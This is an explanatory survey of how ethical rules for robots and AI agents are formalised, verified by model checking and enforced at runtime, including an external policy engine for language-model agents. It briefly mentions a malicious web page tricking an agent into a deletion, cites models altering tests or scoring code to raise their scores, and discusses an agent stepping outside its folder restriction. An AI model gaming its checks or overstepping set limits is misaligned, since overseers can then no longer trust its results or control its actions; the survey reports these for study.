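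Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance and doubts that more careful drafting would prevent it, since programmers have always overlooked flaws of this kind. The thesis proposes ways to limit it and compares them in small decision processes. It is hard to limit norm avoidance without also blocking acceptable behaviour. For example, a driver who waits until six o'clock, when parking becomes free, also times her actions so that a rule no longer applies, but nobody objects to this. To treat her differently from the taxi, a program would need information about each rule's purpose.

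## Can anyone prove or enforce that an agent keeps its rules?

The taxi that waited until evening broke none of its norms, so even a proof that it complied would have missed the problem. Engineers who say they have verified an ethical agent could be making any of three claims. For a care robot, these are:

- The rules are right. The robot ought to respect a competent patient's refusal, and its rules include every exception that matters.
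- The robot's reasoning follows the rules. If it believes that a competent patient has refused a tablet, it never decides to give her the tablet.
- The robot's conduct follows the rules. No competent patient on the ward ever gets a tablet from it that she has refused.

Formal proof works best on an agent's reasoning, because mathematics can describe a program precisely and completely. In slides on autonomous systems, the computer scientist Michael Fisher writes that verifying the decision-making part of a system establishes "not what system does, but what it tries to do". A proof about the agent's conduct also needs a model of the ward, the sensors and the motors, and its conclusion is no better than that model. No proof can establish that the rules are right, though a proof can show that they give the expected answer in cases where people agree on one.

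### Searching every case

Fisher and his colleagues mostly use model checking. A model checker exhaustively searches a model of everything a system could do for a violation of a stated property. If it finds one, it returns the steps that led there, and if it finds none, the property holds throughout the model. However, the model must be small enough to search, and the number of combinations grows quickly, from 1,024 for ten yes-or-no facts to more than a billion for thirty.

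To keep the model small, the researchers check only the part of the system that makes high-level decisions. They write it as a BDI agent, a program organised around beliefs, desires and intentions. Its beliefs are its information about the world, and they may be false. Its desires are long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is actively pursuing. The agent repeatedly takes in new information, selects a rule that fits its beliefs and goals, and carries it out. Ordinary control software handles the steering and the motors.

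The model checker then takes the place of the outside world. Whenever the agent would receive information, the checker supplies one possible combination of facts and follows what the agent does. It then goes back and does the same for every other combination. Because this checks the agent's decision for every input it could get, the engineers don't have to predict how the world will behave.

### An emergency landing

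*Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) applies this method to ETHAN, the agent that reasons about ethics only in emergencies. When something unexpected happens, a separate planner proposes new plans and marks each one with the ethical principles it would break. Every plan may break at least one principle, but an aircraft in trouble still has to land somewhere, so ETHAN has an ethical policy that ranks the principles by how bad it is to break each one. It prefers plans that break less serious principles and, if the violations are equally serious, the plan with fewer of them.

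The example is an unmanned aircraft making an emergency landing. From most to least serious, its principles are not to harm people, not to harm animals, not to damage itself and not to damage property. It may have up to four places to land:

| Landing site | Principle the landing would break |
|---|---|
| Empty field | none |
| Empty public road | do not damage property |
| Field with overhead power lines | do not damage property |
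| Field with people in it | do not harm people |

For the general proof, the researchers replaced the planner with a component that marked plans at random, and the model checker went through every combination of marks. According to Dennis and Slavkovik, this showed that the agent selected a plan only if every other plan was marked as breaking a more serious principle. The researchers also checked every combination of the four landing sites and confirmed, for example, that the aircraft lands on the road only if the empty field is unavailable.

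The proof shows that the agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". If the aircraft's camera misses a family having a picnic, the planner marks the field as empty and the agent lands on them. The proof still holds, because the agent chose the best plan given what it believed.

The proof also takes the marks and the ranking as given. A plan either breaks a principle or doesn't, so a large field with one person in a far corner ranks below a power line that supplies a hospital. The road and the power lines rank equally because each has one mark for property, although the people who depend on the electricity would probably not see them as equal.

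### The house that would not evacuate

The landing example tests the rules as well as the reasoning, because the researchers decided beforehand which landing was right. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher cite a mistake in a system they had built with others as a reason to reject some developers' view that such tests are unnecessary. Those developers argue that a system is correct by construction if the people affected have approved its values and the order of those values.

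The system was a smart home that judged its actions by HERA's version of the doctrine of double effect. In the example, a fire breaks out at night. The house can turn on the lights and tell people to evacuate, but they can leave only if they can see. The developers gave the lights being on a value of −1, because they use electricity, and people being safe a value of +10. Turning on the lights and evacuating everyone scores 9, so the decision looks easy.

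The house refused to evacuate. Having the lights on counted as a bad consequence, but it also let people see, leave and reach safety. The lights were therefore a bad means to a good end, which the doctrine forbids. The developers had not noticed the problem, and somebody asked to approve the model would probably have missed it too, because "electricity has a small cost" and "do not use bad means to good ends" both sound reasonable. Checking that the house always evacuates when there is a fire, by day or night, would expose the mistake.

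The developers could not at first agree on a repair. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a separate result of the lights being on, which would make it a side effect and no longer a means of escape. This would not be enough in the simplified model they published, because their conditions also require the agent to intend at least one consequence with a positive value. The only intended consequences in the model are that the lights are on and that people leave the house, but the only consequence with a positive value is that people are safe. Somebody would also have to list safety as an intention, so it would be wise to run the check again after each repair.

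### A separate ethical layer for a robot

The researchers found it harder to verify an existing robot. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015), Dennis, Fisher and Winfield tried to verify Winfield's robot that kept others out of a hole. They rewrote its decision-making in special languages, modelled its surroundings as a five-by-five grid, and calculated how likely the robot was to rescue the "human". The results differed greatly from those of the experiments, largely because the grid was so unlike the real arena.

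Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, therefore designed a robot with verification in mind. They put all the ethical reasoning in a separate layer, between the software that proposes tasks and the software that carries them out. The layer works as follows:

1. A simulator predicts where each proposed task would leave the robot and the human. It assumes that the human is walking in a straight line towards some object and doesn't know which objects are dangerous.
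2. A decision module checks the predictions. If every proposed task would leave the human too close to danger, it asks a planner for more options.
3. The planner adds three points on the human's path where the robot could step in.
4. The decision module compares all the tasks and picks the best.

A recorder called an ethical black box logs the robot's beliefs, its options, their scores and the rule that settled the choice, so investigators can reconstruct any decision. Unlike an ethical governor that only vetoes actions, the planner lets the robot start a rescue.

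The decision module uses Asimov's three laws. Bremner and colleagues chose them because they are simple and well known, and don't claim they are adequate. The module first compares tasks by how far they would keep the human from danger, then by how well they obey any order, and then by how safe they are for the robot. It moves to the next measure only if tasks tie, which they do when both are good enough. For example, two tasks tie on human safety if both keep the human more than 1.5 metres from danger. Whoever sets this distance therefore decides when the robot may obey an order even though another task would keep the human slightly safer.

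The researchers tested the layer on two small Nao robots, one of which played the human, in an arena of 3 by 2.5 metres. Object A was dangerous and object B was safe.

| The "human" | The ethical robot's goal | What the ethical robot did |
|---|---|---|
| stood still | A, without an order | went to B instead |
| stood still | A, on the human's order | went to A |
| walked towards A | B, without an order | stopped the human, then went to B |
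| walked towards A | A, on the human's order | stopped the human, then went to A |

In a fifth experiment, the researchers added a rule that the robot should reach the meeting point as early as possible while the human was still far from danger. They also shortened the danger distance to 1 metre. The robot now stood directly in the human's path instead of approaching from the side, but it stopped the human much closer to the dangerous object.

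Bremner and colleagues report one trial of each experiment, which they say was typical of several. The conditions were easy. The "human" moved at 2 centimetres per second, half the rescuer's speed, and always stopped when the two came within half a metre of each other. The rescuer got the position of everything from cameras around the arena. The trials show that the parts of the layer work together on a real robot, but they are weak evidence that the layer could protect a person, who would walk much faster and might not stop.

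### What the proof about the robot covers

Bremner and colleagues also used a model checker to prove one property for each of Asimov's laws:

- The robot never chooses a task if another would keep the human significantly safer.
- If it chooses a task that takes it further from where it was told to go, the alternative would have put the human in more danger.
- If it chooses a task that is more dangerous for itself, the alternative would have been worse for the human or for obeying the order.

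With two tasks to choose from, the model had 1,192 states and each proof took less than a minute. With three tasks, the researchers gave up after a week. The checker was checking impossible inputs, such as task 1 being safer than task 2, task 2 safer than task 3, and task 3 safer than task 1. After they excluded these circular rankings, the model had about 1.7 million states and each proof took between 64 and 76 hours.

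Excluding circles also let Bremner and colleagues prove that the robot always chooses some task. When the options form a circle, none is best, so the robot picks nothing and lets the human walk on. They argue that the exclusion is safe because distances in real space can't form such circles. For less certain assumptions, engineers can add a monitor that checks them while the robot runs and reports when one is false, so people know the proof no longer applies.

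The proof covers three tasks, but in the rescue experiments the decision module chose between five: the two objects and three meeting points. Bremner and colleagues say that three are enough because the planner adds three, but the module compares these with the tasks it already had. The result probably holds for five, since the module compares them in the same way, though the model checker did not establish this.

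A more serious limit is that the checker did not verify how the robot works out which task is safer. It took the answer as an input and tried every possibility. The published definition of this comparison is reversed, so a robot that followed it literally would prefer the task that leaves the human closer to danger. This must be a mistake in the paper, because the real robot behaved correctly. But if the code had contained the same mistake, all three proofs would still have succeeded, and only the experiments would have revealed it.

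### Enforcing rules while the robot runs

These proofs depend on a small decision module whose rules engineers can read. A controller that has learned its behaviour from data may have no such module, and a hospital may want to change a robot's rules after buying it. The alternative, runtime enforcement, checks the agent's actions while it runs and blocks or changes any that break the rules. Neufeld's normative supervisor does this for a learning agent. An enforcer handles only the current situation, so it doesn't need to search millions of states, but it also doesn't guarantee in advance that an acceptable action will be available.

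De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, built an enforcer for a humanoid robot that helps diabetes patients with diet and exercise in a rehabilitation centre. They wrote nine rules in a format called SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural). Each rule has a default and may have a series of exceptions. The main rule for training sessions is:

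- If the patient is not exercising, show her the next exercise after one minute,
- unless she did fewer repetitions than expected, in which case encourage her,
- unless the robot has already encouraged her, in which case ask her on the screen how she wants to continue,
- unless the exercise has caused physical problems, in which case suspend the session and alert a nurse.

A compiler turns each rule into part of an abstract state machine, a formal model made of if-then updates that a computer can run directly. Call the opening condition C₀, the exceptions C₁, C₂ and so on, and the matching duties O₀, O₁, O₂ and so on. For a rule with two exceptions, the program is:

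- if C₀ holds and C₁ does not, the duty is O₀;
- if C₀ and C₁ hold and C₂ does not, the duty is O₁;
- if C₀, C₁ and C₂ all hold, the duty is O₂.

Before the robot starts work, engineers can test the model for conflicts, such as duties to open and close a door at the same time. During operation, a monitor turns sensor readings into conditions, such as "too warm" for a room at 26°C or above. The state machine then determines the robot's duties, and another component turns them into tasks that override the robot's existing plans. Engineers can load new rules without changing the rest of the robot's software.

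De Sanctis and colleagues tested the enforcer on 750 randomly generated situations, and it produced the expected duties every time. It took 76.1 milliseconds on average and never more than 104, which is fast enough for a robot coaching a patient. The state machine accounted for only 1.68 milliseconds of this. In further tests with artificial rule sets, the state machine's running time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses. It took about 15 milliseconds on a set about as large as a published set of 39 rules for a self-driving car.

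In the 750 tests, a program supplied the conditions and recorded the resulting duties, so no robot had to recognise a tired patient or help her. The expected answers came from the same interpretation of the rules that the enforcer uses. The tests are therefore good evidence that the reasoning follows the rules, but they can't show whether a rule is bad.

At least one of the rules looks bad. An exception counts only if all the exceptions before it also hold. A patient who completes every repetition and then feels chest pain has not done "fewer repetitions than expected", so the robot shows her the next exercise. De Sanctis and colleagues say they chose this order to avoid needless interruptions, and that the robot's basic program should handle severe problems. The same structure is harder to defend in their mealtime rule:

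- If the patient is not ready to eat, remind her,
- unless she is asleep, in which case wake her gently,
- unless she is in REM sleep, in which case let her sleep and tell a nurse,
- unless she is at risk of hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar), in which case alert a nurse.

If she is awake and at risk of hypoglycaemia, this rule only makes the robot remind her to eat. The researchers had revised the rules after interviewing four experts, but all four were computing researchers who had published on SLEEC rules, and a nurse might have spotted the problem.

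The researchers also ran the training rule on a real humanoid robot called ARI, which showed a user an exercise and asked how they wanted to continue. This prototype did not yet handle time limits, such as the one-minute rest before the next exercise. The enforcer also relies on the robot's software to carry out each duty, so an order to alert a nurse helps only if the message reaches the nurse.

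### Checking a language model's actions from outside

Some agents let a large language model choose their actions, such as installing software, making payments or sending messages to other agents. The model's reasoning is not a short list of rules that a model checker could search. Developers can put rules in its instructions, but it may misinterpret them or follow them only in part. Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026), in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, propose a system called AgenticRei that checks each action outside the model:

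1. It intercepts the action and reduces it to a subject, an action and a resource, such as "this agent, delete, user record".
2. A logic engine compares this with the organisation's policies and permits or prohibits the action. If no rule applies or something goes wrong, the engine refuses.
3. If the engine permits the action, it goes ahead, and the agent receives a list of any duties that follow. Otherwise the agent receives a refusal.

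The language model plays no part in the verdict, so if a malicious web page tricks the agent into trying to delete a user's record, the engine still blocks the deletion. But AgenticRei doesn't prevent the trick, and it can't stop a harmful action that the policies permit.

Joshi and colleagues mainly argue that governing an agent takes more than deciding what it may do. In their language, a permission can carry an obligation. For example, an agent may install software on a company computer but must then notify the head of information security. A dispensation can waive an obligation in particular circumstances. Priorities between rules settle conflicts, so a permission to export data with approval from a named compliance authority can override a general ban on exports. The engine also applies rules by category, so a ban on reading health information covers genetic test results once somebody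 classifies them as health information.

They somewhat overstate the case when they say that widely used policy engines can't express most of this, since they acknowledge that one existing standard, XACML, has a limited form of obligation and that programmers can build others by hand. Still, stating a duty together with the permission that triggers it makes the duty harder to forget and easier to audit.

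The engine can enforce a prohibition more firmly than an obligation. It can block an installation, but it can't make the agent send the notification afterwards. It records the duty with a deadline and raises an alarm if the agent misses it, but by then the software is already running. Joshi and colleagues want to collect signed receipts as proof that an agent has done its duty, but are still working on this.

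They measured only speed. Each decision took less than 10 milliseconds on one computer, a result they call preliminary. Their prototype handles permissions, prohibitions, obligations, dispensations and priorities. It only simulates the credential check, by comparing the issuer's name with a trusted list without verifying a signature. They have not finished connecting the prototype to the software that companies use to run agents. They also propose using language models to translate written regulations into policies, with a formal check of the result.

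They don't report how many violations the engine stops or how many legitimate actions it blocks. It could block many legitimate actions if the policies contain mistakes. In one of their examples, a payments agent is supposed to get treasury approval for high-value payments and report payments above a legal threshold. But the published policy permits payments only with treasury approval, whatever the amount, and the engine refuses any action that no policy permits. Unless another policy allowed it, the agent could not pay a £5 invoice without treasury approval, and if it got approval, it would have to report the payment to the financial authorities.

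## Why are ethical rules hard to make precise enough for a machine?

The payments agent that could not pay a £5 invoice was following a precise policy, but the author had left out a condition. Harm is much harder to describe than payments. Isaac Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. Most people understand this law at once, but it is hard to write as a logic program.

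### Five drafts of the First Law

The obvious first draft forbids an act A if it injures any human H:

```
forbidden(A) :- human(H), injures(A, H).
```

This rules out surgery. If swelling blocks a patient's throat, somebody may have to cut an opening in her windpipe, a procedure called an emergency tracheostomy. The cut is an injury, so the robot must let her suffocate. A second draft adds an exception for injuries that spare the same person something worse:

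```
forbidden(A) :- human(H), injures(A, H), not spares_worse(A, H).
```

Because H refers to the same person throughout the rule, the robot can't cut up one patient to save another. But it may now operate on a competent patient who has refused surgery. Requiring consent would prevent this, but an unconscious patient can't consent, so the robot would have to let her suffocate after all.

Both drafts also assume that the robot can tell for certain whether an act will injure someone. In practice it can only estimate the risk, since even a cup of tea might scald. A third draft could forbid acts with more than a 1% chance of injury, but that rule would allow a 0.9% chance of killing someone and forbid a 1.1% chance of bruising them. Small risks also add up. If a robot performs 200 acts a day, each with an independent 0.9% chance of injury, there is an 84% chance that it injures somebody that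 day. Multiplying each risk by the severity of the injury would stop the rule from treating a bruise like a death, but it requires a scale for comparing injuries. Gerdes and Thornton avoided needing such a scale by replacing harm with collisions.

A fourth draft adds the clause about inaction:

```
required(A) :- human(H), in_danger(H), prevents_harm(A, H).
```

If the robot could save a child either by stopping a car or by pulling her out of its way, this rule requires it to do both. The rule also makes the tracheostomy a problem again. In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2025) imagine a rescue robot that finds a citizen performing one on a victim in a disaster zone. Read literally, the First Law might require the robot to stop the citizen. The exception in the second draft doesn't help, because it covers only the robot's own acts.

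The fifth draft has to specify whose harm counts. Szabo and Modgil's main example is FROBO, a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital in a country under military blockade. An unconscious patient is in the room on the right, and a large supply of insulin is in the room on the left. FROBO can deal with only one of the fires. Suppose a programmer defines danger like this:

```
in_danger(H) :- in_room(H, R), on_fire(R).
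```

FROBO then saves the patient. If the programmer adds a line for diabetics who will run out of insulin, FROBO has to fight both fires, which it can't do. Asimov's sentence doesn't specify which definition is right.

### Doubtful cases and missing exceptions

All five drafts leave "injury" and "harm" undefined. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that general terms have a settled core of meaning and a border of doubtful cases, a feature he called open texture. In his best-known example, a rule that bans vehicles from a park plainly covers cars, but its wording doesn't settle whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Similarly, a broken arm is clearly an injury, but it is less clear whether a robot injures a patient if it frightens her, or bruises her while catching her. A longer definition, such as "damage to the body that lasts more than a day", also has doubtful cases.

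A rule can also lack a necessary exception even when its wording is clear. An ambulance is certainly a vehicle, but Szabo and Modgil argue that it should enter the park to reach an injured person. That exception needs exceptions too, for example if the ambulance is only on a training run.

Moral particularists, such as the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, think that moral principles can't capture every case, because a feature that counts in favour of one act may count against another. The pleasure an act gives is usually a point in its favour, but a torturer's pleasure makes torture worse. Generalists reply that the feature was badly described, and that pleasure in something innocent always counts in an act's favour. They also point out that people learn moral words from limited examples and then apply them to new cases, which would be hard to explain if the cases had no pattern in common.

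This is a good argument that a pattern exists, but it doesn't show that anyone can write the pattern down in rules short enough to use. The repaired principle about pleasure doesn't help a programmer much either, because a program would need moral judgement to recognise what is innocent.

Lawyers have long dealt with similar problems. In *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language eFLINT*, van Binsbergen, Esterhuyse and Müller (2026) say that applying a norm takes interpretation (deciding what it means), qualification (establishing the facts of the case in the norm's terms) and assessment (working out whether those facts comply). They regard the first two as subjective, but once people have written down the results, a program can do the assessment unambiguously. They conclude that no system can prevent every violation by design, so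 it must also be able to detect violations and respond with penalties or compensation.

### From sensor readings to moral facts

Whenever a robot acts, it has to work out for itself how its rules apply. Briggs illustrates the difficulty in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* with an imaginary robot that has a single rule, which forbids it to knock down a tower of soda cans that doesn't belong to its operator. The robot refuses an order to knock down a red tower that belongs to somebody else. But when the operator tells it to stand in front of the tower and go straight ahead, it drives into the cans because nobody programmed it to infer what would happen.

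A programmer can add that inference, but the red tower might be hidden behind another one, or a neighbouring tower might fall on it. If the robot can also throw things and repaint towers, the list of possible consequences becomes enormous. Even if the programmer listed them all, the robot could spend its time checking irrelevant ones. This is a version of the frame problem, the difficulty of working out which consequences matter without going through all of them.

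The operator can also lie. Briggs improves the robot step by step:

- A robot that believes everything hears that its sensor is faulty and the tower is really green. It knocks the tower down.
- The next robot trusts its own sensors. The operator claims that the owner has given him the tower, and the robot knocks it down.
- Another robot stops believing anyone who gives it a forbidden order. An honest user who has mixed up the towers then can't explain the mistake, and the robot becomes useless to her.

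Briggs concludes that the robot needs a theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and intend. It should find out whether the operator knows the rule, knows what the order will do, and still wants it done. But the robot's evidence for this comes largely from what the operator says. A present-day language model can predict that driving into a tower will knock it down, so the first trick is now easier to prevent. The lie about ownership could still fool any agent that cannot check who owns the tower.

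### How much reasoning can an agent afford?

A richer language lets programmers state rules more exactly. Van Binsbergen and colleagues, for example, distinguish permission from power. Someone may have the power to commit a company to a purchase by signing an agreement, even though the company has not permitted her to sign. Programmers can't express this power using only obligation, permission and prohibition.

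Richer languages can also make reasoning slower. Szabo and Modgil note that inference takes linear time in propositional defeasible logic, which has rules with exceptions but no variables, so doubling the number of rules about doubles the time. But without variables, a programmer has to write a separate copy of a rule for every combination of people and things it covers. For example, a rule about any nurse giving any drug to any patient needs a million copies for 50 nurses, 200 drugs and 100 patients.

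Every known general method for deciding problems in classical propositional logic takes exponential time in the worst case. With sixty yes-or-no facts, a computer that checked a billion combinations per second would need over 36 years. Good solvers usually find shortcuts, but nobody can guarantee one for every problem. First-order logic, which adds "every" and "some", is undecidable. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine for every formula whether it is provable. If a formula has no proof, a prover may search forever, so a robot that acts only on proofs may have no way to determine when to stop waiting for one.

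Calculating consequences can be just as slow. With ten possible actions at each of ten steps, there are ten billion sequences to compare. Szabo and Modgil add that prediction takes a lot of computation when facts are uncertain or other agents are involved, and that learning by trial and error can be disastrous when lives are at stake.

An agent that must act within seconds therefore needs people to do the checks that take a lot of computation beforehand and give it a simple set of rules, as in runtime enforcement. It also needs a default action in case it runs out of time. Stopping is a sensible default for a robot that carries trays, but not for FROBO, because both rooms burn down if it takes too long to decide.

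### Checking rules for conflicts

SLEEC rules, the format used for the robot that coaches diabetes patients, are simple enough for software to check. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, describe how ethicists, lawyers, engineers and users can write them together. They choose a principle, such as autonomy, and then a measurable stand-in for it, such as the user's assent, which the robot can detect by voice recognition. Their example is a robot called ALMI, which helps people with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. Two of its original rules are:

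- When the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within 2 minutes.
- When the user is on the floor, call emergency support within 4 minutes, unless she does not assent, in which case do not call for 4 minutes.

Suppose the user falls at 12:00 and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds at 12:01. The robot must call by 12:03 but may not call until 12:04. A model checker finds this conflict automatically. Calinescu and colleagues suggest cutting the ban on calling to one minute, which lets the robot call in time. But the shorter ban also applies when there is no fire, so if a user refuses help merely because she is embarrassed by her fall, the robot may call after only a minute. Giving the smoke alarm priority would resolve the conflict without this side effect.

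A second tool found a worse fault: the rule forbids ALMI to call for help when the user is unconscious and needs it most, because she can't assent. The revised rule forbids the call only if the user is responsive and does not assent. ALMI therefore needs a new ability to check whether she is responsive, for example by asking "Are you okay?" and checking for a reply.

*LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) describes the second tool, which looks for five kinds of fault:

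- a rule that always leads to a violation when triggered;
- a rule that leads to a conflict only in some situations;
- a rule that adds nothing to the others;
- a set of rules that prevents something desirable;
- a set of rules that allows something undesirable.

For the last two, somebody has to list what is desirable or undesirable. The tool could find the fault involving the unconscious person only because someone had thought of the need to help her.

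Some conflicts arise because people change their minds. In an example from *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026), new consent settings limit how a system may track a patient while it is monitoring her vital signs outdoors. The controller cannot continue without violating the new settings, or stop without defeating the purpose of the monitoring.

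The word "unless" is hard to formalise even in this restricted format. Assadi and Inverardi report that earlier formalisations treated it as "or", which led to inconsistencies when a rule had several exceptions. The definitions that replaced this one also differ: De Sanctis and colleagues apply a later exception only if all the earlier ones hold, while Calinescu and colleagues let it apply on its own. Under Calinescu and colleagues' definition, the diabetes robot's mealtime rule would alert a nurse even if the patient at risk of low blood sugar was awake.

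### Translating prose into formal norms

Writing formal rules by hand is slow. Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, cite anecdotal evidence that an experienced coder manages four or five pages of law a day. They asked several language models to translate part of an Australian telecommunications code about complaints into formal rules, and compared the results with 52 rules written by experts. The best models reproduced 36 of the 52 (69%), matching both the conditions and the duty. In the most precise run, 29 of 36 generated rules (81%) matched an expert's. Some of the unmatched rules were reasonable readings that the experts had left out.

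The models labelled obligations, permissions and prohibitions correctly every time, but they did not consistently use the same name for the same thing. One model might write "resolveIn15Days" in one rule and "resolvedBy15Days" in another. A person can see that these mean the same thing, but a logic program treats them as unrelated, so a fact stated under one name never triggers a rule that uses the other. Cross-references failed for the same reason. One clause allows a company to close a complaint if it has complied with certain other clauses, but none of the translated rules could establish that it had.

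The comparison also assumes that there is one right translation. Horner and colleagues describe an experiment in which three experienced coders independently formalised parts of the Australian Copyright Act. None of their rules matched exactly, and only about 3% matched in meaning. After the coders agreed on a vocabulary, 26% to 53% of the rules matched in meaning. These figures concern a different text, but they suggest that part of a model's measured error rate reflects disagreement between human readers.

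More recent results are no better, though they don't specifically concern norms. In *FOL-Proof* (2026), a computer could not parse 1,288 of 3,000 translations (43%) by language models on one benchmark. These failures are at least easy to detect, but *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) lists errors that produce valid formulas with the wrong meaning, such as confusing "every" with "some", reversing a condition, or inventing a statement. If a program reverses "if the patient refuses, tell the nurse", it will infer a refusal every time the robot speaks to the nurse.

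Asking another model to check the translation doesn't solve this. On the same benchmark, the best learned checker in *FOL-Proof* scored 63.9% on a measure where guessing would score about 50%. The paper's own checker, which follows fixed rules, wrongly accepted only ten translations, all from two sentence patterns that may be ambiguous.

*Safe Autoformalization* (2026) looks for sufficient conditions and necessary conditions for a statement, instead of a single translation. For harm, a broken bone might be sufficient, and some change for the worse might be necessary. The doubtful cases meet the necessary condition but not the sufficient one, and a cautious robot could refer them to a person.

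Even a rule that has been correctly translated into logic can give the wrong answer if it is applied to the wrong facts. In *Policy-as-logic for robust reasoning over rules* (2026), a language model extracts the facts of a case and a solver applies a policy written as an answer set program. This brought significant gains for objective policies, but the benefit was limited for subjective ones because the model made mistakes in extracting the facts.

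### Weighing theories by their reliability

Formalisation is harder when people disagree about which moral theory to formalise. They sometimes disagree even about which theory a program contains. Two philosophers and a computer scientist classified the 49 papers in Tolmeijer and colleagues' survey by ethical theory, and after several rounds they still could not agree on four.

One response is to give each theory a weight, called a credence, that reflects how many people support it. Szabo and Modgil argue that the weights should also depend on how reliable each theory is in the situation. FROBO's small computer predicts that the blockade will last, so utilitarianism favours saving the insulin. A more thorough analysis would have shown that the blockade was likely to end soon. FROBO's duty-based rule, to fight fires where someone is in immediate danger, doesn't depend on that prediction.

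Suppose the starting credence is 0.6 for utilitarianism and 0.4 for the duty-based theory. The prediction about the insulin is unreliable, so Szabo and Modgil give utilitarianism a reliability of 0.1 for the left room. All the other reliabilities are 1. In one version of their method, a theory's credence for each room becomes the lower of its starting credence and its reliability for that room. For the left room this gives 0.1 and 0.4, which are then rescaled to 0.2 and 0.8 so that they add up to 1. The credences for the right room stay at 0.6 and 0.4. FROBO then multiplies each theory's score for a room by the theory's credence for that room and adds the results.

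| | Credence, left | Score, left | Credence, right | Score, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 0.2 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Duty-based theory | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 | 3 |
| Weighted total | | 0.2 | | 1.2 |

FROBO saves the patient, but it would have done so without the adjustment, since the original credences give 0.6 for the left room and 1.2 for the right. The adjustment would change the choice if the duty-based theory scored the right room at 1 instead of 3. The insulin would then score higher under the original credences, by 0.6 to 0.4, while the patient would score higher under the adjusted ones, by 0.4 to 0.2.

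The method can also choose an option that scores lower under every theory. In another example, the left room scores 1 and the right room 0 under act utilitarianism. Under two-level utilitarianism, which normally follows rules and calculates consequences only when the rules are inadequate, they score 4 and 3. But if the theories' respective credences are 0.6 and 0.4 for the left room and 0.13 and 0.87 for the right, the totals are 2.2 for the left and 2.61 for the right, so FROBO goes right.

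Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined, and argue that it isn't necessarily a fault. But the reversal depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. If we subtract 3 from both of the second theory's scores, they become 1 and 0. The theory still prefers the left room by the same amount, but the totals are now 1 and 0, so FROBO goes left. The subtraction can change the ranking only because the credences differ between the rooms. Anyone using the method therefore has to justify each theory's zero point, as well as the reliability of 0.1.

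### Norms written in prose

Developers of language models often leave norms in ordinary language. Anthropic, for example, publishes a document it calls a constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave, and uses it to train them. Software teams also write instructions for coding agents in files, often named AGENTS.md, that the agents read when they work on a project.

Rules written in prose can cover cases that nobody listed. A model trained on medical texts can classify a tracheostomy as treatment, so "do not injure people" needs no separate exception for it. But a conflict checker can't search prose as it searches ALMI's rules, and nobody can prove that a model will interpret the prose the same way each time. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) tries to make such instructions checkable by translating them into code, but this again raises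 the problem of preserving their meaning in translation.

Cheong, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *(No) Separation of Concerns*, report that developers already put ethical statements in configuration files, but that nobody knows whether agents follow them. These statements record what the team wants but don't enforce it. The paper recommends backing them up with automatic checks where possible and referring other ethical choices to a person. For example, an agent that adds a feature may also decide how long to keep users' data, and a developer who approves the code may not notice that choice.

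These recommendations come from a review of 33 philosophical papers, and no software team has tested them. The automatic checks also need protection. Cheong and colleagues cite evidence that advanced models have changed tests or scoring code to raise their own scores.

Even an agent that tries to follow its instructions may find them incomplete. In one of Cheong and colleagues' examples, a configuration file restricts an agent to one folder, and the agent finds a password exposed in a file outside that folder. The agent could fix the file, report the password or do nothing. The password may remain exposed if the agent stays within its instructions, but to fix the file, the agent must decide for itself that the restriction has an exception.
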